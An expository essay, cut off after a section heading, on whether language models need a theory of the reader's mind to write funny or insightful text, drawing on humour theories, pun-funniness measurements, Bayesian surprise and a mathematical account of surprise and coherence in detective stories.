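# Theory of mind, humour and insight in text written by language models

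## What is the argument that good writing needs a model of the reader?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to other people and to predict from these what they will think or do. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, largely in children. Researchers now also look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because many readers find the models' prose neither funny nor enlightening, even though it is fluent and well organised on almost any subject. One explanation is that a text is funny or insightful only in relation to what its reader already knows and believes. If so, a writer who doesn't understand the reader will fail to be funny or insightful, however fluent the prose.

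Whether a joke works can depend on what the reader already knows. In one joke, a panhandler approaches a man outside a theatre. The man gives him nothing and says, "Neither a borrower nor a lender be. William Shakespeare." The panhandler answers, "Fuck you! David Mamet." To see what is funny, a reader needs to know that Mamet is an American playwright with a reputation for profane dialogue. Without that knowledge, the reply is just an insult followed by a stranger's name.

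The joke comes from the philosopher Ted Cohen's *Jokes* (1999), and First Things' *Pure Jokes* reprints it with his explanation of why it works. Cohen called a joke conditional if it works only for an audience that brings something to it. He concluded that every joke is conditional to some degree, since the audience must at least understand the language. He also held that listeners must already have the relevant knowledge, without anyone telling them. A reader who learned the missing fact about Mamet from a footnote would probably not laugh.

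### The basic terms

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numerical connections. Given the words "the man gave the panhandler a", it assigns a high probability to "dollar" and a very low one to "giraffe". The program writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and predicting again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in developing a language model. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of existing material while an algorithm adjusts its connections to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers may train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Pretraining on text rewards only a match with what somebody has already written, while post-training can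 reward an effect on a person, though that person is usually a paid rater and not someone who chose to read.

A text is coherent when its parts fit together and support one another. Surprise is the gap between what a reader expected and what the text says. Insight is a change in a reader's understanding that the reader did not expect and finds justified afterwards. An editor can judge much of a text's coherence from the page alone, but whether it is surprising or insightful depends on who is reading it.

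Common ground is what a writer and reader both know and assume the other knows. Mamet's reputation is common ground between two theatregoers, so the teller of the joke can rely on it without mentioning it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that all human communication relies on common ground. People who talk to each other model each other's mental states, and readers do something similar with an absent author, forming a partial picture of who the author is and what the author takes for granted.

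An audience model is any representation of what the intended readers know, believe and care about. It can be explicit, like a written profile that a writer consults, or implicit, present only in a trained network's internal workings.

### The argument in four steps

1. Whether a text is funny or insightful depends on what its reader already believes.
2. To produce such texts reliably, a writer must represent those beliefs.
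3. Training teaches a text generator to continue text plausibly, and this secures coherence.
4. So a better text generator need not be a funnier or more insightful one.

"Need not" in the conclusion means only that skill at continuing text does not guarantee funny writing. A generator could still be very funny. Step 2 includes the word "reliably" because anyone can repeat a joke that has already worked, or hit on a good line by luck. The step applies to a writer who has to produce a new joke for a given audience and succeed more often than chance would.

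Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3 only if a network can learn to continue text plausibly without also learning to represent readers. If learning to predict text well also taught a network to model its audience, networks that generated better text would tend to be better at comedy too. Bender and colleagues asserted the strongest form of this assumption. They wrote that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", and could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They also questioned the coherence in step 3, arguing that readers are so used to finding meaning in language that they supply much of the coherence themselves.

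A related argument, often made alongside this one, is about where a text came from. On this view, two identical texts could differ in value if a person wrote one and a machine wrote the other. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, holds that readers care about the mind that produced the words as well as the words themselves. Dan Cohen, in his newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, similarly traces the annoyance with AI text to the lack of a fellow mind behind it. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026) replies that claims of this kind are "usually asserted rather than argued". The four-step argument is about how the words affect a reader, who may have no idea who wrote them, so experiments can provide direct evidence about it.

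### Four abilities under one name

"Theory of mind" covers several abilities a writer might have. Psychologists still debate how to define the term and whether it refers to a single entity (Dowker and Frye, 2025, *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*). The argument about writing requires distinguishing four abilities.

One kind of theory of mind is tracking what characters in a story believe. Most theory-of-mind tests of language models measure this, typically with some form of the false-belief task, in which the model must predict what a character will do when the character's belief differs from the facts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn against treating success on one such task as proof of the general ability. This mistake is easy to make. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025)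 motivates its research partly by the danger that a model will fail to understand a user with harmful intent, but it tests models with story prompts.

A joke writer may need to predict what the audience will think even when the audience can get the joke without thinking about any character's mind. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably*, a study of people with Alzheimer's dementia, used fifteen cartoons. Five were slapstick or behavioural jokes that viewers could follow without thinking about anyone's mind, five depended on a character's ignorance or false belief, and five depended on deception. Even for the slapstick cartoons, whoever drew them had to judge what viewers would expect to happen next.

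A speaker also has to track what the listener knows. Arvidsson, Pagmar and Uddén (2022), in *When did you stop speaking to yourself?*, asked 29 children aged 11 to 12 and 29 adolescents aged 15 to 16 to refer to things for an addressee whose knowledge they had to infer. In a survey afterwards, the two groups made similar assumptions about what the addressees knew, but the younger group had not consistently adapted its wording to those assumptions. According to *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, this result suggests that the ability to attribute knowledge to others and the ability to use it in speech develop partly separately. The groups were small, but the finding suggests testing language models for the same gap, since a model might correctly answer a question about what a reader knows and then fail to take it into account when writing.

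An essayist or comedian who writes a book for general readers is writing for many different people, none of whom can interrupt to say that they are lost. Benchmarks seldom test whether a model can account for such readers, but one of the 46 kinds of task in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests awareness of what a reader knows. The 22 models tested averaged over 70% on that task, while the median on questions about what another person can perceive was only about 20%. A single score for theory of mind would have hidden this wide spread. Tong, Yue and colleagues suspect that the models did well on the reader task by picking up stylistic habits from explanatory writing, which routinely spells out what a newcomer doesn't know. Even if the models succeeded without relying on such habits, the result would show only that they can identify a gap in a reader's knowledge, not that they know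 what would make that reader laugh.

The last ability is anticipating what readers will think the writer intends, which irony depends on. Suppose someone praises a t-shirt that both speaker and hearer know is hideous. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* explains that to hear sarcasm rather than a kind lie, the hearer must see that the speaker knows that the hearer knows the praise is insincere. An ironic writer has to predict that whole chain of reasoning in the reader. The paper adds that people may sometimes recognise irony without working through the chain.

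The argument about writing is mostly about keeping track of readers and anticipating how they will take the writer's intentions, while the usual tests of language models mostly measure how well a model keeps track of characters. Scores on those tests are therefore weaker evidence than they look, whether a high score is used against the argument or a low score for it.

### From making sense to having something to say

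In 2019 the complaint about machine-written text was that it made no sense. OpenAI had just released GPT-2, an early language model, with samples of its output. Constantin (2019) observed in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that the samples read naturally to anyone who skimmed them. When she read closely, she found contradictions. In a fake press release, unicorns had a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. In a fantasy passage, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

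Constantin noticed the absurdities in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but missed those in one about video games, which did not. How coherent the text seemed depended partly on how much she cared about the subject. She concluded that a writer can achieve a convincing style by knowing which words tend to go together, and that only concentrated reading exposes the lack of reasoning.

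Models have since become far more coherent, and the complaint has changed. Putanumonit's *Slop Readers* (2026), a post on a personal blog, discusses AI-written catering websites that promise moments instead of food. The blogger gave Claude a short prompt and got back a plain description of an oak-fired smoker, with prices per pound and a refusal to cook chicken. He found it a little obnoxious but usable, and concluded that bad AI prose comes from having nothing to tell the reader. He blames the people who rated model outputs during post-training, who he says rewarded paragraphs that sounded literary and did not ask whether they were still thinking about an essay a month later. He gives no data for this. The post also omits the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much of the catering text's substance came from him.

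A June 2026 post on Putanumonit turns the complaint into a clear version of step 2. An academic reviewer may be hostile but has to keep reading, while an online reader can close the tab at any time. To write for this free reader, the blogger argues, a writer must simulate them and imagine them asking "why am I reading this?" at every turn. In each passage the writer makes a promise that a later passage has to keep. Readers drift off if the writer promises too little, and give up if too many promises stay open for too long. Graders, human or machine, are captive readers, and so are language models, which never get bored or miss a reference. In his view, models can infer something about free readers from prose written for them, but cannot yet simulate one. The "yet" makes this a forecast about current methods, not a claim that simulating such a reader is impossible in principle. He also has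 a professional stake in the question, since he works as a writer at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, as Putanumonit's *Cult Writing* (2026) explains.

Others reach step 2 for different reasons. The programmer Bram Cohen, in *How Humor Works*, treats laughter as a signal of group membership. In his view, a joke separates the people who get it from those who don't, so explaining it to everybody ruins it. He thinks language models mistake humour for mere incongruity, as would someone who had read many jokes without getting any. The humour researcher Tony Veale holds that writing jokes requires theory of mind. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that writes persuasive arguments, is based on the premise that persuasive writers must anticipate their audience's attitudes, beliefs and arguments, and it has a separate component for this.

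### Which steps are in dispute

Few people dispute step 1 for jokes. It is less obvious for insight, because the quality of an explanation seems to depend on the facts it explains as well as on the reader's earlier confusion.

Step 2 is more disputed, mainly over how much a writer has to represent about the reader. If hearers can sometimes recognise irony by a shortcut, writers may have shortcuts too, such as a stock of forms that usually work. A writer could also produce many drafts and let real readers choose among them, in which case the readers would supply the knowledge of the audience.

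Step 3 is the most contested. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Max Read calls the idea that next-word prediction leads to dull prose satisfying and possibly true, but says nobody knows, because nobody has really tried to build a model that is great at writing. Following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, he attributes much of the blandness to post-training and to a lack of customers who will pay for anything better. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* disputes the premise that Bender and colleagues supplied. It separates seven claims that people make under the "stochastic parrot" label and rejects outright the claim that models merely chain words together by frequency, because trained networks build rich internal representations. This does not show that models represent readers, but it removes one reason for thinking they could not.

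All of these doubts carry over to step 4. Its cautious wording also makes it hard to refute, since even a very funny model would be compatible with "need not". Evidence can test the stronger claim that models have become much more coherent without becoming much funnier or more insightful.

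## Why would humour and insight depend on what the reader already believes?

Theories of humour disagree about why people laugh, but according to nearly all of them, the audience must supply something that the words leave out. *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (Krikmann, 2006) sorts the theories into three traditional families. Superiority theories trace laughter to hostility towards a person or group, release theories to the venting of forbidden impulses, and incongruity theories to a clash between two ways of understanding the same thing. Incongruity theorists have given the most detailed accounts of how reading a text leads to laughter, so their work is the best place to test step 1 of the argument, that a text is funny only in relation to what its reader believes.

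### Incongruity and its resolution

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed that a reader gets a joke in two stages. *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (Ritchie, 1999) illustrates this with one of Suls's examples. A jury finds O'Riley not guilty of armed robbery. "Wonderful," says O'Riley, "does that mean I can keep the money?" At first the question makes no sense, since an innocent man has no money to keep. The reader then looks for a rule that would make the question follow from the story, and recalls that juries sometimes acquit the guilty. Someone who didn't know this could notice that the question was odd but couldn't make sense of it.

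Suls also thought that the reader predicts a particular ending, such as O'Riley asking whether he can go. Ritchie objects that nobody has shown that readers predict this line rather than, say, "Thank you", or that the joke depends on such a prediction. The reader certainly needs beliefs about trials, but the punchline may upset only a loose expectation of what comes next.

Theorists have sometimes disagreed about a joke because they disagreed about how its audience understands it. In one riddle, a cookie cries because its mother has been "a wafer so long". Thomas Shultz held that listeners first take "wafer" to mean a biscuit and then hear "away for". Pepicello and Weisberg, citing an informal study, replied that most people hear "away for" first, which would change where the incongruity lies. The words of the riddle are the same on both analyses, so settling the matter required asking listeners.

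There is some evidence that incongruity makes a sentence funnier, and more so when readers can resolve it. In *Humor experience facilitates ongoing cognitive tasks*, readers gave puns an average funniness rating of 3.63, compared with 3.08 for sentences that were merely incongruous and 2.53 for ordinary ones. They also found the merely incongruous sentences harder to understand.

### The doctor joke, step by step

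The linguist Victor Raskin (1985) stated the incongruity theory in terms of scripts. A script is what someone knows about a familiar kind of situation, such as visiting a doctor. On his account, a text contains a joke if it fits two different scripts, at least in part, and the scripts are opposed in some way, for instance because one is expected and the other is not.

His standard example has a patient with bronchitis arriving at a doctor's house. "Is the doctor at home?" the patient whispers. "No," the doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back. "Come right in." To get the joke, a reader needs a series of beliefs:

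1. When the patient speaks, the reader must believe that sick people call on doctors, that a doctor might see them at home, and that bronchitis can reduce a voice to a whisper. The whisper then looks like a symptom.
2. When the wife whispers too, the reader must believe that healthy people usually whisper to keep a secret. Her youth and looks are also out of place in a story about a medical visit.
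3. When she invites him in, the reader must believe that a patient has no reason to enter a house without a doctor in it. At this point the medical script fails.
4. To replace it, the reader must know the stereotype of the lover who visits while the husband is out. The whispering, the wife's looks and the doctor's absence now all make sense.

Krikmann points out that a reader could get little of this from the meanings of the words. Using Raskin's rules for combining word meanings, a reader could conclude only that the wife has failed to understand that the patient won't find the doctor. To reach the lover script, the reader needs general knowledge of the world and proceeds by intuitive trial and error. The joke has also aged, since a reader who has never heard of doctors receiving patients at home may be confused by the first line.

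Jokes differ in how much knowledge they need. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) observes that simple puns require only common sense and the meanings of ordinary words, while topical jokes may rely on obscure facts about people and events. In a British example from Ritchie, a journalist wrote that Kevin Keegan "isn't fit to lace George Best's drinks". The reader has to know that Best was a brilliant footballer who drank heavily, that Keegan was a less gifted player, and that football fans say a poor player isn't fit to lace a better player's boots.

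The right beliefs seem necessary for a joke to work, but a reader can hold them all and still not laugh. *What's in a pun?* separates the ability to recognise a text as a joke from the ability to find it funny. The doctor joke illustrates the difference well. Aharoni reports in *The Two Scripts Theory* that Raskin himself called it "the most hated joke in humor research". Aharoni also complains that theorists miss other ways of being funny when they force every joke into two scripts.

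### Values and mistaken assumptions

The doctor joke depends mostly on factual beliefs. The psychologists McGraw and Warren (2010) also considered values, proposing in *Benign Violations* that people are amused when a situation seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. It can seem acceptable because another norm permits it, because the person doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote.

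In one of their experiments, 80 undergraduates read about either a church or a credit union raffling off a Hummer, a large and showy car, to promote itself. In response to the church version, 92% of the students who never attended church reported amusement, compared with 62% of the churchgoers. Roughly equal shares of both groups, 69% and 65%, reported disgust. This comes close to a direct test of step 1, because different readers saw identical words. However, only 39 students read the church version, and churchgoers may differ from other students in more than their attachment to churches.

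Another of their stories makes the theory look less precise. In it, a pork company hires a rabbi as its spokesperson. Of the participants, 62% said they laughed, but only 12% both laughed and called the behaviour immoral. The joke depends on knowing that Jewish law forbids pork. But if it is a violation at all, most of those who laughed saw it as a violation of something milder than morality, and a theory that counts every oddity as a violation is hard to refute. McGraw has used this flexibility to explain why comedies do worse abroad than dramas and action films. In Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), he says that what makes a violation harmless varies between cultures, and that physical comedy is the exception because anyone can see what has gone wrong.

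In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams proposed that mirth is a reward for catching one's own mistakes. People constantly make quick assumptions, and some are wrong. They notice an open contradiction without trying. *Hee Hee=MC2*, the Washington Examiner's review of the book, gives the example of someone who plans to use Fred's office while he is away and then finds him at his desk. Hidden contradictions take effort to find, and on this theory pleasure evolved to make that effort worthwhile. The theory also requires that the mistake be harmless and that the person adopted the mistaken belief without noticing. MindBlog's *why we laugh* (2011) illustrates this with the line "I wondered why the Frisbee was getting bigger, and then it hit me." Most readers automatically take "it hit me" to mean that the narrator understood, then remember the Frisbee and realise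 that it struck the narrator.

Under this theory, the writer must know which assumption readers will make without prompting. Someone who thinks of the flying Frisbee immediately has no mistake to discover. But foreseeing a joke doesn't always spoil it, which is a problem for the theory. Humor Code, a website about humour research, cites studies from 1955 and 1974 suggesting that comedy is funnier when it is easier to predict. Speed may matter too. In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, participants found puns funnier when the clash between meanings was greater, and they moved on faster from the puns they found funnier. Perhaps readers enjoy a joke most when the knowledge it depends on comes to mind at once, which would also explain why a footnote about David Mamet doesn't help.

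### Measuring what makes a pun funny

Most of these theories are too loose to quantify. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, made one kind of incongruity measurable by considering only puns on words that sound alike. Their main example is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out", where the reader considers both "hare" and "hair".

Their model assumes that the reader weighs two possible meanings using the other words in the sentence. Each word may be there because it relates to the intended meaning, or it may be irrelevant. To measure how strongly people associate each word with each meaning, the researchers asked 200 people to rate pairs such as "magician" and "hare". They calculated two quantities from these ratings and from how common the words are in general.

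Ambiguity is high when both meanings are about equally likely. If p is the probability of one meaning given the words of the sentence, then

Ambiguity = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

This is the entropy of the two meanings, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one meaning is certain and peaks at about 0.693 (using natural logarithms) when the two are equally likely.

Distinctiveness is high when different words support the two meanings. Let F₁ be the probability of each way of dividing the sentence into relevant and irrelevant words if the first meaning is right, and F₂ the same for the second meaning. Then

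Distinctiveness = D(F₁‖F₂) + D(F₂‖F₁), where D(F₁‖F₂) = Σ F₁ log(F₁/F₂)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Adding the divergences in both directions gives the same result whichever meaning comes first.

Kao and colleagues then had 100 people rate 235 sentences for funniness. The set contained 65 puns, 40 "de-punned" versions with one word changed, and 130 ordinary sentences that used the same words. The sentences below come from two of these groups, and a funniness score of zero is roughly average.

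| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.57 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| The professor got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.58 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.06 | 2.79 | −0.40 |
| It was an emotional wedding. Even the cake was in tiers. | 0.33 | 3.42 | 1.54 |
| It was an emotional wedding. Even the mother-in-law was in tiers. | 0.69 | 2.92 | 0.06 |

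The mother-in-law sentence has the highest possible ambiguity on this measure, but people hardly found it funny. The cake sentence is about half as ambiguous, and people found it much funnier because "cake" suggests tiers and "emotional" suggests tears.

Across all 235 sentences, funniness correlated with ambiguity at 0.33 and with distinctiveness at 0.21. Together, the two measures accounted for only 14.5% of the variation in the ratings, and this slightly overstates how well the model predicts funniness, because the researchers set two of its constants to fit the same ratings. The model also ignores word order, so it gave a low score to a joke people liked about successful actors who were "on a role".

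The same team ran a larger follow-up, whose data He, Peng and Liang (2019) reanalysed in *Pun Generation with Surprise*. They found that ambiguity had a correlation of 0.59 with funniness across puns and ordinary sentences together, but 0.00 among the puns alone. Linglib's *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns*, a summary of the follow-up, gives a similar figure of 0.03. Distinctiveness still had a correlation of 0.27 among the puns, and 0.41 in a separate set of 33 puns that He and colleagues collected. So ambiguity helps to distinguish puns from ordinary sentences, and distinctiveness helps a little to predict how funny a pun is.

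He and colleagues also devised a measure of surprise, which is high when the pun word is much more unexpected next to its immediate neighbours than in the sentence as a whole. For example, "dyed a little inside" is odd until the reader recalls that the speaker swallowed food colouring. The measure separated puns from other sentences well, but among puns it had no statistically significant link to funniness in either dataset.

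The reader's knowledge enters the model through the ratings of word pairs. A reader who had never heard of magicians pulling rabbits out of hats would see no link between "magician" and "hare", and would find the first sentence in the table much like the second. But the researchers averaged the ratings of many people, both for the word pairs and for funniness, so the results describe a typical reader and don't show how much readers differ. When He and colleagues checked how well individual raters agreed about the same sentences, the average correlation was only 0.3, even after they dropped the ten most eccentric raters. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, but some probably reflects differences in what people know and like.

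### One sentence and three readers

The novelist Arthur Koestler argued in *The Act of Creation* (1964) that jokes and scientific discoveries come from the same mental act, the sudden joining of two frames of reference. According to Krikmann, Koestler thought that what is in the recipient's memory partly determines whether this produces a laugh or a discovery. If he was right, insight should depend on the reader much as humour does.

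Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who study attention and machine learning, proposed a way to measure how much a message changes someone's mind. They called it Bayesian surprise. It is the divergence of the person's later beliefs from the earlier ones:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | text) log₂ [P(h | text) / P(h)]

Here P(h) is the reader's confidence in a hypothesis h before reading, P(h | text) is their confidence afterwards, and the sum is over all the hypotheses. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

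Suppose an essay defends the claim that in a group of 23 people, two of them probably share a birthday, and offers the sentence "Twenty-three people make 253 pairs." Ana understands basic probability but has never met this puzzle, and her confidence in the claim is 0.1. She had been imagining the chance that somebody shares her own birthday. The sentence makes her see that every pair is another chance of a match, and her confidence rises to 0.9. Her Bayesian surprise is

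0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

Ben learned the puzzle at school. His confidence is 0.9 both before and after, so his surprise is 0 bits. Chloe starts at 0.1, like Ana, but doesn't see what pairs have to do with birthdays, so she stays at 0.1 and her surprise is also 0 bits.

All three read the same five words. To choose that sentence for Ana, a writer would have to know that she doubts the claim and understands enough probability to see why the number of pairs matters. The writer should cut the sentence for Ben. Chloe first needs a sentence explaining that each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching, but Ana might find that explanation tedious.

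Insight here depends on the facts as well as on the reader. Ana gains an insight only if she previously believed something else and the mathematics supports the change.

The surprise measure depends only on how far a belief moves, not why, so a reader can be surprised without gaining insight. Suppose the essay had falsely said that most births fall in the same few weeks of the year. If Ana believed this, her confidence could still rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which is the same 2.5 bits of surprise, but she would no longer think the change justified once she learned the truth about births. Her confidence could also rise by that much because the essay said that every statistician accepts the claim. That would be a good reason to believe it, but she would understand the puzzle no better than before.

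The measure is also limited because it requires a starting probability, and some of the best insights introduce an idea the reader has never considered. If Ana had never thought about shared birthdays, a starting confidence of 0.1 would be artificial, and a starting confidence of zero would make the surprise infinite.

### How well do human writers know their readers?

In *Relevance* (1986), the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber built a general theory of communication on a similar idea. They proposed that a remark is more relevant to someone the more it improves that person's assumptions and the less effort it takes to process. New information has an effect only by combining with what the hearer already assumes. It may support an existing assumption, contradict one, or lead to a conclusion that follows only from the old and new information together. A remark fails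 if the hearer already knows it, as Ben did, or if it connects with nothing the hearer knows, as happened to Chloe.

Relevance theory also explains why a writer can't solve the problem by including everything. Each explanation added for Chloe takes Ana effort to read and gives her nothing. The theory is hard to test, though, because researchers have no agreed way to measure effects and effort separately and weigh one against the other.

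People often misjudge their audience. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when predicting what others know the "curse of knowledge". In the best-known demonstration, part of her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of famous songs on a table and predict how often listeners would name the song. The tappers predicted about 50%, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

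Writers make a similar mistake. In *Egocentrism over E-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had people send each other sarcastic and serious messages. The senders expected readers to tell which was which nearly 80% of the time, but the readers managed 56%, and guessing would have given 50%. These experiments support step 2 by showing what goes wrong when a writer's picture of the reader is poor. They also show that people don't have a reliable model of their readers by default, so a fair comparison with machines can't assume they do.

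Research on theory of mind and humour has mostly concerned people who hear or read jokes. Francesca Happé, Hiram Brownell and Ellen Winner reported in 1999 that people who had had strokes in the right half of the brain struggled more with stories and cartoons that depended on a character's ignorance or mistaken belief than with other material. Before the brain-imaging study *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, 48 Chinese speakers rated the verbal jokes it would use. They judged that jokes in which the listener has to fill a gap in the story needed more backward reasoning than jokes based on exaggeration or ambiguity. These findings link theory of mind to understanding some jokes, but they don't show whether people with better theory of mind also write better jokes.

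Joke writers' own advice is more direct, if less rigorous. Kim and Chilton's *HumorSkills* summarises several manuals, which tell writers to choose material the audience can relate to, draw on knowledge that a group shares, and notice details that other people have missed. To follow that last piece of advice, a writer needs some idea of what the audience has already noticed.

### Can selection replace foresight?

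Some texts are good even though nobody seems to have fitted them to a reader in advance. Folk jokes, for example, have no identifiable author. People change them in the retelling, pass on the versions that get a laugh and forget the rest, so nobody needs to have planned the result. *Victor Raskin on jokes* mentions in passing that jokes have evolved over time.

The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius apparently wrote his *Meditations* as private notes, and readers have found insight in them for centuries. This is weaker evidence against step 2 than it looks, because someone who writes for himself still has a reader, and he knows that reader's beliefs unusually well. The more strangers resemble him, the more his notes can help them. Many comedians likewise use themselves as a stand-in for the audience, keeping whatever makes them laugh. The curse of knowledge arises when a writer does this for readers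 who don't know what he knows.

The psychologist Donald Campbell offered a more general challenge in 1960, arguing that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, much as evolution does. By "blind" he meant that people produce ideas without knowing beforehand which will succeed, not that the ideas are random. Dean Keith Simonton later developed this into a theory of creative careers. He found that creators' most successful works tend to come from the periods when they produce the most work, and that their rate of success doesn't improve steadily with experience. If creators could foresee what would succeed, we would expect them to get better at it. Critics reply that experts' ideas are far from blind, and Simonton came to treat blindness as a matter of degree.

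A writer who produces many drafts and keeps the best still needs a picture of the reader to choose among them. Suppose that each draft has a 1% chance of making a certain reader laugh, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 drafts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A writer who can always recognise a successful draft gets the full 63%. One who picks a draft at random has only a 1% chance, so the whole improvement comes from knowing what that reader finds funny.

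With selection, therefore, the knowledge of the audience comes from the selector rather than the writer. For a folk joke, the selectors are the listeners who laugh and the tellers who remember which version worked. For a stand-up comedian, they may be the crowds at small clubs. The selector can also be a program. Kim and Chilton's system writes 30 captions for a picture, then uses a language model tuned to the humour of young adults to choose five.

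A talk at CHum (2025), a workshop on computational humour, presented most jokes as tiny changes to a familiar script. In one example, a barman agrees to serve a pair of jumper cables as long as they don't "start anything". A writer can reuse a stock form like the bar-room script without picturing a particular reader, because earlier tellers have already found that audiences recognise it. But the writer still relies on the current audience knowing what jumper cables do.

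Step 2 is therefore too strong if it means that the writer must have a picture of the reader's beliefs. The process as a whole must use information about the reader, but this may come from the writer, from the person or program that chooses between drafts, or from forms that have worked on similar people before.

Selection by real readers also has limits, because readers have to sit through many failures. It fits the text to the people who did the selecting, so a story about a church raffle might do much worse in a church newsletter if non-churchgoers had picked it. And an essayist who publishes once, for strangers, gets their reactions too late to use, so whoever chooses between the drafts has to predict those reactions.

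## Can a text be coherent and still offer no surprise or insight?

The four-step argument treats coherence and surprise as separate qualities, so a program could improve at one without improving at the other. Ratings often combine the two. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) used language models to rate how surprising story endings were, from 1 to 5. An ending scored 1 if it was obvious from the start or made no sense, and 5 if it was surprising even though the story had contained enough clues to predict it. A score of 1 therefore doesn't distinguish a predictable story from an incoherent one.

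Detective stories make it easier to separate coherence from surprise, because the reader is uncertain about one well-defined thing, the culprit's identity. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) uses these stories to define the two qualities mathematically and to work out when a story can have both.

### Three readers of a murder mystery

Their main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926). Dr Sheppard narrates the story and helps the detective, Hercule Poirot, investigate. Suspicion falls on the victim's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needed money and has disappeared. The killer turns out to be Sheppard, who used a dictaphone to fake an alibi. His own narration contains all the clues, including a moved chair that points to where he hid the machine.

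A reader model takes the story so far and gives each suspect a probability of being the culprit. Wagner and colleagues define several idealised readers, of which three matter here:

- The gullible reader takes clues at face value. This reader trusts Sheppard because he is the narrator, and settles on Paton.
- The brilliant reader draws the best possible conclusions from the clues. This reader notices the chair and Sheppard's evasions, and comes to suspect him.
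- The know-it-all reader also knows everything there is to know about how such stories get written, including the author's habits.

Even the know-it-all reader can be unsure how a story will end, because several endings may still be possible. Charles Dickens died before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and other writers have since given it different endings. Real readers fall somewhere between the gullible reader and the know-it-all.

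The know-it-all reader serves as the standard for measuring the others. If K(y) is the probability that the know-it-all gives to suspect y, and M(y) is the probability that some other reader gives, then

Uninformedness of M = −Σ K(y) log₂ M(y)

A reader's uninformedness is the cross-entropy between the know-it-all's probabilities and the reader's. It is high when the reader gives little probability to the suspects whom the know-it-all thinks likely. At the start of a story nobody has any clues, so every reader gives each suspect the same probability. With four suspects, each reader's uninformedness is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

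Three further quantities follow from it:

- A reader's surprise is the amount by which their uninformedness has risen above its starting level. A reader with positive surprise is worse off than someone who knows nothing, because the story has misled them.
- Clue effectiveness is the amount by which the brilliant reader's uninformedness has fallen below its starting level. It serves as the measure of coherence, since in a coherent mystery the clues support the solution.
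- The intelligence gap is a reader's uninformedness minus the brilliant reader's.

Wagner and colleagues prove that

Surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ intelligence gap

These quantities are averages over all the stories a given writer might produce, but a single story can show how they fit together. Suppose there are four suspects, and just before the detective names the culprit, the know-it-all reader is certain who it is. Only the culprit's term then remains in the sum, so a reader's uninformedness is −log₂ of the probability they give to the culprit.

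The gullible reader gives the culprit a probability of 0.05, so their uninformedness rises from 2 bits to 4.32, and their surprise is 2.32 bits. The brilliant reader gives the culprit 0.9, so their uninformedness falls from 2 bits to 0.15, and clue effectiveness is 1.85 bits. The intelligence gap is 4.32 − 0.15 = 4.17 bits, which is the sum of surprise and clue effectiveness.

Changing the two readers' probabilities gives two familiar kinds of bad mystery:

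| Story | Gullible reader's probability | Brilliant reader's probability | Surprise (bits) | Clue effectiveness (bits) | Intelligence gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clues mislead at first but support the solution | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 4.17 |
| The solution comes from nowhere | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| The culprit is obvious | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.85 | 1.85 | 0 |

A detective story with an obvious culprit is perfectly coherent but surprises nobody. If nothing in the story points to the solution, even a brilliant reader can only guess. A reader who knows the author's habits might still be certain, for example because the culprit in this author's stories is always the butler.

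No experiment could refute this result, because it follows almost entirely from the definitions. The starting 2 bits are subtracted to get surprise and added to get clue effectiveness, so they cancel, leaving only the difference between the two readers. The published theorem has an inequality because it treats surprise as a threshold that the reader's error must exceed. Still, the algebra shows that if a reader interprets every clue as well as possible, the difference between the two readers is zero, and any clue that makes the story more coherent also makes it less surprising.

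### How one person can be both readers

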